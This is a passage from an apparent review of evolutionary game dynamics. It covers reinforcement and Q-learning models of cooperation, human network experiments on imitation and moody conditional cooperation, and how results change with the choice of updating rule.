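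In reinforcement learning, the variable is one player's probability of cooperating, whereas in a population it is the share of cooperators. Two learners therefore need two equations, in which each player's payoffs depend on the other's probability.

The result holds only for small steps and over a limited period of time. With full-sized steps, every round of mutual cooperation in the donation game divides a player's probability of defecting by six. Two learners who start at 50% therefore have a 20% chance of cooperating in every round forever, although cooperation always declines under the replicator equation. With steps a thousandth as large, this chance is practically zero. In some games, small steps only delay the departure from the replicator equation. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, the players' probabilities cycle forever under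 the replicator equation, but Cross learners eventually settle on fixed choices by chance.

Börgers and Sarin found another limit, which is that payoffs below the target can add an effect called probability matching to the equation. In the prisoner's dilemma with a target of 2, players who cooperate 20% of the time become more cooperative on average, whereas the replicator equation predicts a decline in cooperation. Disappointment drives them away from defection, even though cooperating would have given them a lower payoff.

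### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning lets players respond differently to different circumstances, which the modeller calls states. A state might be the number of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Each player keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future payoff from taking action a in state s. After earning π and arriving in a new state s′, the player changes the value of the action just taken:

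Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ × (highest value in state s′)].

Here α is the learning rate, although it stood for the target in the previous section. Players with a low α rely more on past experience. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight players give the next round relative to the present one. Players usually choose the action with the higher value, but with a small probability ε they pick at random.

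Take α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a donation game with a benefit of 1.1 and a cost of 0.1, and let a player average its payoffs over four neighbours. Two neighbours cooperated in the last round. In that state the player's value is 5 for cooperating and 5.1 for defecting, so it would normally defect. By chance it tries cooperating. Three neighbours now cooperate, and the player earns 3 × 1.1/4 − 0.1 = 0.725. If the highest value in the new state is 6, the value of cooperating becomes

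0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (0.725 + 0.9 × 6) = 5.11.

This is just above 5.1, so the player will cooperate the next time it is in the old state. Defecting would have earned 0.1 more in this round. At γ = 0.9, giving up that 0.1 is worthwhile if it leads to a state whose value is at least 0.11 higher.

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner in an unchanging environment finds the best policy if it tries every action often enough and gradually lowers its learning rate. Bloembergen and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer holds when several players learn at once, because each player's environment changes as the others learn.

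Without states, Q-learning resembles the population dynamics of the earlier sections. Suppose players choose between their two values by the logit formula with noise τ. For small steps, the probability of cooperating in the donation game then follows approximately

dp/dt = αp(1 − p)[−c/τ − ln(p/(1 − p))].

The first term in the bracket is the replicator equation, and the second pulls players towards an even mixture. The two terms balance at p = 1/(1 + exp(c/τ)), or 12% when c = 1 and τ = 0.5, the same share as under logit choice. The approximation assumes that players update both values in every round, whereas ordinary Q-learners update only the value of the action they took. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) presents a learning algorithm that follows dynamics other than the replicator equation when its revision protocol is changed.

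### Why learners who look ahead can cooperate

According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, two Q-learners cooperate a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma if they value both past experience and the future, and moderately if they value only past experience.

They often do so by win-stay-lose-shift, repeating an action after a good payoff and changing it after a bad one. Suppose both players follow this rule in the donation game, and one defects once. The defector earns b and defects again, while the exploited cooperator switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both return to cooperation. Compared with continued cooperation, the defector gains c in the first round and loses b − c in the second. Defecting therefore lowers its discounted payoff if γ is above c/(b − c), which is 0.25 for b = 5 and c = 1. This calculation explains why farsighted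 players keep cooperating once they follow the rule, but not how they learn it.

Giving players more foresight does not always increase cooperation. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule to improve structured cooperation* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lattice where each player has four neighbours and the temptation payoff is slightly above the reward for mutual cooperation. The learning signal is a weighted average of the game payoff and the player's reputation, which rises by one point with each cooperation and falls by one with each defection. Cooperation was highest at intermediate values of the discount factor γ and collapsed when γ was very close to 1, whatever the weight on reputation. It also stayed low when the learning rate α was extremely small. Some of the cooperation at other settings is unsurprising, because the signal directly rewards a good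 record of cooperating, and the game payoffs have no effect when reputation has all the weight.

### Public goods with a smaller multiplier

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 people on a lattice, where each starts a public goods game with its four neighbours. Players know only whether cooperators outnumber defectors among those neighbours, equal them or are fewer. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the smallest multiplier r that sustained cooperation was much lower than under the Fermi rule:

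| Model | Cooperation appears above r = |
|---|---|
| Fermi rule (β = 10), one at a time | 4.59 |
| Fermi rule, everyone at once | 4.80 |
| Q-learning, everyone at once | 3.29 |
| Q-learning, players may stay out for a fixed payoff of 1 | 2.02 |

At r = 3.29, contributors get back 0.66 of each unit they contribute, so the game is a dilemma. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators survived in clusters, but under Q-learning they were scattered. Zheng and colleagues explain that a player with one cooperating neighbour earns more in the short term by defecting, but defecting tends to return the neighbourhood to universal defection, where nobody earns anything. Farsighted players therefore sometimes contribute even when most of their neighbours do not.

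The last threshold is almost as low as it could be, because each member of a group made up only of contributors earns r − 1, which exceeds the payoff for staying out only if r is above 2. Raising r further did not always increase cooperation, which fell as r rose from 2.13 to 2.50.

In this model, a player learns only from the payoff of the game it starts itself, although it also takes part in its neighbours' games. Using the total payoff instead would make it a different learning model, and the threshold might change.

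### More neighbours, and when learners harm cooperation

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) asked whether players cooperate more when they observe more people. They simulated 2,500 players on a lattice for two million rounds, using the donation game from the worked example. Each player had between 1 and 12 neighbours and knew how many of them had cooperated.

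Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. With one neighbour, players cooperated only when they chose at random. With twelve, they rarely cooperated for more than one round in a row, which Ku and colleagues attribute to too much information. A table for three neighbours has 8 values, while one for twelve has 26, and players seldom visit the states in which many neighbours cooperate.

In this design, additional neighbours give a player more partners in the game as well as more information. If players draw their neighbours independently, a player who draws one neighbour is drawn by that neighbour in return only a quarter of the time. The neighbour it observes therefore usually doesn't notice its cooperation, which could explain the low cooperation without any lack of information. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) reports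 that more connections favour cooperation, in a model where players also choose whether to deliberate.

On scale-free networks, Ku and colleagues found that cooperation peaked among players with four neighbours and was close to zero among hubs. Hubs usually sustain cooperation under imitation, but much less so when players average their payoffs, as they did in this study. In *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies*, Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2007) had found that the overall level of cooperation among Q-learners varied little across many kinds of network.

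Reinforcement learners can also reduce cooperation in a population that contains imitators. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, simulated groups on scale-free hypergraphs in which some players used the Fermi rule and others used reinforcement learning. The learners promoted cooperation when the dilemma was severe and inhibited it when the dilemma was mild. A plausible reason is that learners cooperate at a moderate rate in both cases, more than imitators do in a severe dilemma and less than they do in a mild one.

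### Judging a model of learners

The Fermi rule requires a modeller to choose only β, whereas Q-learning requires choosing α, γ, ε, the starting values and the definition of the state, and any of these Q-learning choices can change the result. Kai and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reinforcement learning in evolutionary game theory*, argue that learning by trial and error reflects real decisions better than fixed updating rules do. That is a reasonable motivation, but it does not justify particular parameter values. A finding of cooperation is more convincing if it holds over a wide range of α and γ.

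The state determines which strategies players can learn. To follow win-stay-lose-shift, for example, players must respond to both their own last action and the other player's. The players in Du and colleagues' simulations know only their own last action, and those in Ku and colleagues' know only their neighbours' actions, so neither can learn the rule. A more detailed state allows more strategies, but players then need more experience to learn the value of each action in each state.

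Most of these results come from simulation, so the length of the runs matters. With ε = 0.01 and two actions, players depart from their preferred action about once in 200 rounds, so in a laboratory experiment of 100 rounds most of them would never do so. A simulation of two million rounds is as long as 20,000 such experiments. The final level of cooperation may therefore be a poor guide to what people would do in an hour, even if they learn in this way. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) argue that people do learn in this way in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*.

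There are a few exact results. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives a formula that predicts from the learning rate and the payoffs whether Q-learners without states end up cooperating or defecting, if they explore enough and then stop exploring. Q-learners can therefore cooperate even without states, although the 12% in the logit version might suggest otherwise. A simulation of a new learning rule should reproduce a known case like this one before anyone trusts its results on a network.

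Under Q-learning, an individual's payoffs change what it does next within its lifetime, whereas under the Moran process they change how many copies of its strategy there will be. A Q-learner that earns less than its neighbour may keep the same behaviour indefinitely, because it never compares the two payoffs.

Selection can also act on learning rules. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, pairs of players with fixed learning rules adjust their strategies in a repeated donation game until neither has accepted a change for 10,000 steps. The resulting payoffs determine which learning rule spreads. Learners who care only about their own payoff can lose out to learners who also consider the other player's. A population of Q-learners may therefore settle into stable behaviour even though selection would replace its learning rule.

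## Checking the rule against human behaviour

An updating rule for people describes how they act on the information they have, whereas a rule for bacteria can be based on how they reproduce. Experimenters test rules for people by having them play for money on an artificial network. The results differ on whether people copy successful neighbours and whether networks help cooperation. Many of these differences come from the payoffs, the number of neighbours and what players could see.

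### Estimating a rule from recorded choices

Some experimenters measure only population-level behaviour, such as how fast the shares of rock, paper and scissors cycle. *Eigenmanifold in Game* (2026) cites several such tests and reports experiments with continuous strategies. Population-level tests can rule out an equation of motion, but they cannot identify a single updating rule, because several rules can lead to the same equation.

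To identify the rule, the experimenter records each player's last move, the neighbours' moves, the payoffs shown on the screen and the player's next move. Suppose 100 cooperators each had a defecting neighbour who earned €0.40 more, and 62 of them switched to defection. Under the Fermi rule, the logarithm of the odds of switching is β times the payoff difference, so β = ln(62/38)/0.40 = 1.22 per euro. With data on many payoff differences, logistic regression gives the β that makes the observed choices most probable.

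The fitted Fermi rule can then be compared with a rival, such as coin tossing, on the same choices. The log-probability of the choices is −66.4 under the Fermi rule and −69.3 under coin tossing. Akaike's criterion, a common standard, subtracts one from the log-probability for each fitted parameter, which leaves the Fermi rule 1.9 higher. This assumes that the 100 choices are independent, so the evidence is much weaker if five people made all of them.

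### How much do people copy?

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), 400 biology students played in 25 groups of 16. Each group sat on a virtual 4 × 4 lattice with wrapped borders, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earned €0.40 and the cooperator got nothing. Subtracting €0.10 from every payoff gives a donation game with b = 0.30 and c = 0.10. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in the other 10 the computer reshuffled them every round. After each round, players saw their own choice and total payoff and those of their four neighbours.

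About 70% of players cooperated at first in both treatments, and cooperation then declined at about the same pace. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

At the start of the game, 62% of choices matched the strategy of the highest earner in the neighbourhood, as unconditional imitation requires. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* cites this number as the share of choices that imitation explains, but it applies only to the start. The share that did not match, initially 38%, shrank by about 4% of its value each round. Averaged over the whole game, about 75% of choices matched.

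Neither number measures how many people copied, because someone who chooses at random between two strategies matches the highest earner half the time. If 38% of choices were random and failed to match the highest earner, another 38% probably matched by chance. Under the model that Traulsen and colleagues fitted, which makes this correction, only 24% of the first choices were true imitation, rising to about 70% by the last round.

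Even this correction may be too small. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and pointed out that the highest earner was almost always a defector, so anyone who defects seems to be copying. For example, if a defector earns most in 90% of neighbourhoods and people defect 70% of the time regardless of their neighbours, 66% of choices match the highest earner's even though nobody is copying.

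To measure the effect of such coincidences, they kept every player's sequence of choices, moved the players to random positions and counted the matches again, repeating this process 10,000 times. Real players matched the highest earner only slightly more often than the shuffled ones, though the difference was statistically significant.

Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi rule. An experimenter cannot see which neighbour a player compared themselves with, so they used the best-earning neighbour with the other strategy and found β = 1.20 ± 0.25, with payoffs in euros. They then fitted separate curves for cooperators and defectors, which differed. On these curves, a cooperator switches with probability 0.59 when the best-earning defecting neighbour earned €0.40 more, and a defector switches with probability 0.23 when the best-earning cooperating neighbour earned €0.40 less.

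Players also switched strategy when no neighbour was using the other one. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time, although this estimate comes from only 45 cases. Defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time, in 1,400 cases. The 0.23 above is no higher than this 25%, so those switches could have happened without copying.

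Such frequent switching breaks up clusters. Grujić and colleagues simulated the fitted rules on lattices of different sizes. A fixed lattice made no difference under the Fermi rule or under unconditional imitation with the observed random switching. It helped only when they removed the random switching from unconditional imitation.

### Large networks and moody conditional cooperation

A 4 × 4 lattice leaves little room for clusters. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, therefore put 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and the other two payoffs were zero. Simulated players using unconditional imitation on this lattice ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation. Among the students, cooperation fell from above 50% to about 20%, roughly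 the same level as when the computer reshuffled their neighbours. More than 70% of the students' choices matched those of the highest earner in their neighbourhood, but this was also true when neighbours were reshuffled, and nobody said in the questionnaire that they had copied their best neighbour.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) used the same payoffs with 1,229 high school students, 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both, along almost identical curves. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this by simulating the mix of behaviour found in the smaller experiment.

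In both experiments, many players followed a pattern that Grujić and colleagues named moody conditional cooperation. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected rarely cooperated, and having more cooperative neighbours made no difference or made cooperation slightly less likely. In the last part of the 2010 experiment, 91 of the 169 players followed this pattern, 69 always or mostly defected, and 9 always or mostly cooperated.

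Part of this pattern can arise without any moods. Suppose half of the players cooperate with probability 0.8 in every round and the other half with probability 0.2. Most of those who cooperated in the last round belong to the first half, so 68% of them cooperate again, compared with 32% of those who defected. Shuffling the players' positions keeps each player's sequence of moves, so it preserves this gap but removes the dependence on neighbours. That dependence is therefore better evidence that players reacted to what they saw.

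The result for the irregular network is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that hubs help cooperation. In simulations, hubs help mainly when payoffs are totals, but the students saw payoffs per neighbour, so a successful hub did not appear to earn much more than anyone else. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that even these payoffs did not predict the next move, but they did not test whether people would copy a hub whose high total they could see.

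### Fixed networks that sustained cooperation

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that the earlier experiments had used unfavourable games. In theory, a large regular network favours cooperation under death-birth updating only if b/c exceeds k. They put people on rings and linked each person to the nearest one, two or three players on each side.

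In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the computer reshuffled them. In the second, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds, with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. In the treatments where b/c exceeded k, cooperation stabilised, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. In the others, cooperation kept falling and cooperators did not cluster. Whether b/c exceeded k still mattered after b/c itself was controlled for.

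In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) then tested b = 5, c = 1 and four neighbours, which also meets the condition. Their 144 participants played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. Cooperation fell from 50% to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators, so they questioned the conclusion of Rand and colleagues.

But these groups had only 16 members, and the exact threshold for a regular network of that size with four neighbours each is 7. The table gives the exact threshold for each regular network. For games other than donation games, it uses the equivalent ratio (T − S + R − P)/(T − S − R + P), which is 17/3 when T = 10, S = 0, R = 7 and P = 0.

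| Experiment | Group size | k | b/c or equivalent | Threshold at that size | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | fell to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | stable |
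| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | stable |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | fell to 30–40% |

"Stable" describes the favourable online treatments taken together. With the exact threshold, only the result from the large lattice contradicts the theory. Rand and colleagues object that this study had one group on each network and that high school students may experiment more than adults. The first objection is fair, although chance should affect a group of 625 less than a group of 24.

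Random switching raises the b/c ratio that cooperation needs. When b/c exceeded k, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other treatments and 28% in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues. Even at 5.1%, the required ratio is 4.99 for k = 4. The switching rate seems to depend on the game, perhaps because people explore less when cooperation is going well. A model that applies the rate from one experiment to another game could therefore get both the rate and the required ratio wrong.

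Agreement with the threshold does not show that people use death-birth updating. Rand and colleagues suggest that their result could have another cause, because a single cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating when b/c exceeds k. People who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would then produce the same result. The 2012 experiment counts against this explanation, since cooperation declined there even though a cooperator could never earn less than zero.

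### Showing and hiding payoffs

*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* points out that models of cultural evolution assume people can identify the strategies with higher payoffs, whereas genes can spread without anyone having this knowledge. In several network experiments, players could not see their neighbours' payoffs.

Grujić and Lenaerts tested the effect of displaying payoffs by showing five groups their neighbours' moves and payoffs, and four groups only the moves. Average cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly, but players' reasons for switching moves did. In the fitted regression, players switched with probability 0.29 in both treatments when there was no payoff difference. With a difference of ten points, the probability was 0.35 when payoffs were hidden and 0.44 when they were visible.

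So seeing payoffs made people respond more strongly to them, as the Fermi rule assumes. The effect is modest next to that of a player's own last move. In another of their regressions, having cooperated in the last round raised the probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by only 3. The regressions also treat about 7,000 choices as independent, although they came from only nine groups whose players influenced one another, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. Rand and colleagues corrected for this by allowing choices by the same person or in the same session to be correlated.

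Grujić and Lenaerts caution that seeing a richer neighbour may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. Their players also switched more often at larger payoff differences when they could not see those differences, probably because a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns less than its neighbours and has cause to retaliate.

In 2007 Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found no difference between players who saw each neighbour's payoff and players who saw only the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. However, all the players had some payoff information, and none knew how moves produced payoffs, which may have encouraged them to experiment. In a market game by Jose Apesteguia and colleagues, people did copy others, and more so when the gap in earnings was larger.

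In a regression on individual choices from the 2020 experiment, players who saw payoffs cooperated somewhat less. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (2020) cites experiments in which imitation led to selfish behaviour more often than best response did. We would expect this in games where defectors always earn more than the cooperators next to them.

### Copying, conforming, reciprocating or learning

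Moody conditional cooperation describes what people do without explaining why. In 2010, Grujić and colleagues favoured reciprocity as an explanation because the pattern changed when neighbours were new in every round. Under that condition, conditional cooperators cooperated less after meeting more cooperators. But the same 169 people had played all the treatments one after another, whereas Traulsen and colleagues used a separate group for each treatment and found the same moody pattern with fixed and reshuffled neighbours. Direct reciprocity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since rewarding strangers for what earlier neighbours did makes little sense.

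Another candidate is conformity. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the data from the 1,229 students with a model in which people weigh their own interest against conforming. If people only conformed, defectors would cooperate more when more of their neighbours cooperated, but they did not.

As Ezaki and colleagues argued in 2016, learning from one's own payoffs can produce both halves of the moody pattern. Players with many cooperating neighbours earn a lot whether they cooperate or defect, so they repeat whichever action they took. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several ways in which players' habits might evolve, and only reinforcement learning led to stable moody conditional cooperation.

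Introspection, by contrast, does not fit, because in a donation game it predicts the same switching rate whatever the neighbours do.

Most of the experiments could not separate learning from reciprocity, because in a game with fixed payoffs a player's earnings depend only on their own move and the number of cooperating neighbours. With the payoffs of the 2020 experiment, for example, a defector with two cooperating neighbours always earns 14, so nobody can tell from the data whether the defector responded to the 14 points or to the two neighbours.

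A neighbour's payoff is easier to separate from its move, because the payoff also depends on people further away. In the same game, a defector next to a cooperator earns 9 if its other three neighbours defect and 24 if they cooperate. An experimenter can therefore compare cooperators who saw the same moves and earned the same amount but had neighbours with different earnings. If these cooperators switch to defection at the same rate whatever their neighbours earned, they are not copying by payoff.

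The experimenter could vary one thing at a time by using computer-controlled neighbours, which Rand and colleagues recommend for a different purpose, and adding random bonuses to payoffs. The table shows how each of four rules would change a player's chance of cooperating immediately after defecting.

| What the experimenter raises, with the rest unchanged | Fermi copying | Following the majority | Moody conditional cooperation | Learning from own payoff |
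|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a cooperating neighbour | rises | no change | no change | no change |
| Number of cooperating neighbours | rises | rises | no change or falls | no change |
| The player's own payoff | falls | no change | no change | falls |

The second row requires a bonus or deduction to keep the player's own payoff constant. The same players should also face several values of b/c and k, since a rule that fits one game may describe only how people react to that game. Players differ too, so the experimenter should fit rules to individuals as well as to the group. In the 2010 experiment, a model where everyone followed the same average rule reproduced the level of cooperation but not the spread of earnings. A model that added separate groups of stubborn defectors and cooperators reproduced both.

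## Testing whether a result survives a change of rule

Experiments have not settled which updating rule people follow, and different people may follow different ones. Anyone who claims that a network or a payoff promotes cooperation therefore has to check how much the claim depends on the model's rule.

### What the reviews conclude

Szabó and Fáth concluded in 2007 that the outcome of an evolutionary game depends sensitively on the updating rule and the network, and that the number of possible rules and parameters severely limits systematic study. They also cite the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, which holds that every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium under a very wide class of dynamics for well-mixed populations. The two conclusions are compatible because the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the population reaches or whether it comes to rest at all, and it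 does not cover networks.

Roca and colleagues found only two network effects that held for a fairly broad set of rules. Triangles in the network help cooperation in stag hunts, and unequal numbers of neighbours help it in snowdrift games. Best response and weak selection greatly reduced both effects. Roca and colleagues consider it very risky to extend a result to another game, network or rule without checking.

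One example without a network is a harmony game with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.25 for a lone cooperator, 0.75 for a defector who meets one and 0.01 for mutual defection. Cooperating is always the better reply. Two random individuals play once, one of them reproduces with probability proportional to what it has just earned, and its copy replaces a random individual. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector reproduces three times out of four. If 90% of the population cooperates, the parent is a cooperator only 85.5% of the time, so cooperation declines. The calculated chance that a population of 100 starting with 90 cooperators ends with everyone cooperating is only 1.5%. With ten or more games between births, the replicator equation again predicts the outcome well, and cooperation takes over. In a stag hunt, the equation needed about 100 games between births to predict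 the outcome well.

Hauert claimed in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* that lattice effects hardly depend on the rule, and Roca and colleagues rejected this. Part of the disagreement is about the word "rule", which Hauert used both for the order in which players revise their strategies (all at once or one at a time) and for the way they choose whom to copy. Hauert found near independence from the order, and Roca and colleagues mostly agree on that point.

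Hauert found that the copying rule mattered. On a lattice with four neighbours, a cooperator at the corner of a two-by-two block earns 2 + 2S and a defector beside it earns T. Under unconditional imitation the block therefore grows if T is below 2 + 2S, which includes some prisoner's dilemmas. Under imitation-with-self, cooperators could hardly survive in any prisoner's dilemma. The remaining dispute is whether lattices generally help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Roca and colleagues found a substantial effect only under unconditional imitation, and their evidence is stronger because they ran longer simulations and added a comparison with random networks.

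### Why economists and physicists ask different questions

Sandholm explains that economists took up evolutionary models to give Nash equilibrium a foundation and to choose between equilibria when a game has several. Economists usually do not know which updating rule people use, so they look for theorems that hold for a whole class of rules, such as the theorem on when dominated strategies can survive.

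Physicists more often fix a rule, vary the temptation T or the noise, and look for the point where cooperators die out. In many physical systems, microscopic details do not affect behaviour near such a point. Roca and colleagues report that this is partly true of the prisoner's dilemma. Under rules that involve chance, the share of cooperators falls to zero in the same mathematical way, while under unconditional imitation it drops abruptly. Rules that share this pattern can still differ in the value of T at which cooperators disappear. A sociologist who wants to know whether cooperation will last in a particular group needs that value, and cannot get it from the pattern or from a theorem about equilibria.

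More recent work puts many rules into one formula, as the structure coefficient σ does for games with two strategies. Lin and colleagues did the same for imitation rules on hypergraphs, previously a handful of separate variants. But a modeller can compare thresholds only within that family, which contains no innovative rules.

### Letting rules compete

If there is no reason to prefer one rule, one could let the rules evolve too. Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, simulated 5,000 individuals who copied a neighbour's rule together with its strategy. The individuals played a prisoner's dilemma with S = 0 and T between 1 and 2, on networks with an average of six neighbours. Two rules competed at a time, drawn from proportional imitation, unconditional imitation and a "Moran rule", which is death-birth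 updating with everybody revising at once.

Proportional imitation eliminated death-birth updating on every network, so cooperation ended at the same level as under proportional imitation alone. When unconditional imitation competed with death-birth updating on random networks, the population split into cooperators who imitated unconditionally and defectors who used death-birth updating. This produced less cooperation than unconditional imitation alone, but on scale-free networks some mixtures of the two rules produced more.

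On scale-free networks, unconditional imitation alone leads to less cooperation than proportional imitation alone, yet adding unconditional imitators to a population of proportional imitators raised cooperation. The outcome of a mixture can therefore lie outside the range set by the two pure rules.

Cardillo and colleagues conclude that proportional imitation is the rule evolution is most likely to select from the three. The competition favours it partly for a reason unrelated to cooperation. If everyone earns the same, proportional imitators never copy anybody, while individuals using death-birth updating always copy a neighbour and sometimes adopt that neighbour's rule. The number of proportional imitators can therefore grow but not fall. A rule of never revising would also never lose a user, so success in this competition does not show that a rule describes learning well.

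Cardillo and colleagues recognise that rules with frequent changes are at a disadvantage. They report that an earlier lattice study, *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), tested this by letting some unconditional imitators revise only every ten steps. The difference in speed explained only part of the results. The earlier study also found that evolving rules changed nothing in a well-mixed population, where defection still won.

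### Mixing copying with other rules

Suppose some people in a well-mixed population use the Fermi rule and others use aspiration updating. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a selection intensity of 0.1 and a target payoff of 2, the Fermi rule alone leads to universal defection, and aspiration updating alone leads to 49% cooperation. The table shows the long-run share of cooperators when the population mixes the two rules, calculated from the rules themselves.

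| Weight of aspiration updating | Each person always uses the same rule | Each person uses both rules | Weighted average of the pure outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 38% | 5% |
| 50% | 46% | 48% | 24% |

Mixtures of aspiration updaters and imitators have cooperation levels between those of the pure rules but far above their weighted average. Aspiration updaters keep producing cooperators, and under weak selection the imitators copy them almost as readily as they copy defectors. If the imitators used proportional imitation, they would never copy a cooperator, and a population of fixed types would end up at the weighted average. The weighted-average result of Zhou and colleagues for aspiration rules therefore does not generally hold for mixtures that include copying.

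The difference between the middle columns also matters for other mixtures. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) combines payoff copying and conformity within each person, whereas earlier models divided the population into two types.

*Evolutionary game dynamics of combining the imitation and aspiration-driven update rules* reports that adding aspiration updating to imitation raises cooperation in well-mixed prisoner's dilemmas but lowers it in structured populations. *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (2017) describes simulations on a square lattice with S = 0, in which some individuals imitated and others used an innovative rule. For T between 0.8 and 1.04, these populations cooperated less than populations that used only one of the rules. A likely reason is that innovators sometimes defect inside a cluster of cooperators and imitators then copy them.

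Longhao Lin, Chengrui Li and Xiaojie Chen studied a prisoner's dilemma in which people follow a conformity rule with some probability and otherwise respond to payoffs. AIP's *Mixed update rules point to the dynamics of cooperation in simulated populations* (2025) reports that even a small probability of conforming was enough for cooperators to survive, and that their share rose with this probability. The outcome under the mixture probably lies between the outcomes under the two pure rules. Following the majority cannot protect a minority, so cooperators presumably survive because people sometimes depart from the majority. If people departed from it often, conformity alone would leave about half the population cooperating.

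*Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two rules at different speeds. Players can cooperate, defect or stay out, and if either player stays out, both receive a small fixed payoff. Each player has only some of these strategies and chooses among them by introspection over many rounds with the same partner. Much more slowly, the sets of strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population. Sets without cooperation win when introspection is weak, but the set "cooperate or stay out" takes over when introspection is strong and the benefit of cooperation is large enough. With b = 3, c = 1 and a payoff of 0.25 for staying out, two players with this set both cooperate 28% of the time at an introspection strength of 0.1, 66% at 1 and almost always at 10.

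Combining the two rules gives a result outside the range that they produce separately, because the slow process removes the option to defect. When people copy the three strategies directly, defectors displace cooperators, people who stay out displace defectors, and cooperators then return. Under introspection with all three strategies available, players would defect against a cooperating partner. If they always took a better option and took an equally good one half the time, both would cooperate only 6% of the time.

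### A procedure, applied to hubs

A modeller can test a claim about cooperation in four steps:

1. Write down the whole model, including who compares themselves with whom, whether their own payoff counts, the selection intensity, the order of events and whether absent strategies can appear.
2. Change one of these choices at a time and run the model again.
3. Repeat the test from a second starting rule, because choices can interact. The number of neighbours consulted, for example, affects the critical ratio only if people also consider their own payoff.
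4. State the range of games and rules in which the claim holds, and justify the rule from the setting.

Santos and Pacheco's claim that scale-free networks promote cooperation relies on cooperating hubs keeping their strategy. For example, a cooperating hub might have 50 neighbours, each linked only to the hub, 40 of whom cooperate. With S = 0 and T = 1.5, the hub earns 40, each cooperating neighbour earns 1 and each defecting neighbour earns 1.5. The table shows the chance that the hub becomes a defector when it revises its strategy.

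| Choice changed | Rule | Chance that the hub defects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Proportional imitation, total payoffs | 0 |
| Comparison set | Unconditional imitation | 0 |
| Copying by share of payoffs, own payoff included | Imitation-with-self | 16% |
| The same, own payoff left out | Death-birth | 27% |
| Intensity | Fermi rule, β = 10 | practically 0 |
| Intensity | Fermi rule, β = 0.01 | 8% |
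| Innovation | Best response | 100% |
| Payoff measure | Proportional imitation, average payoffs | 9% |

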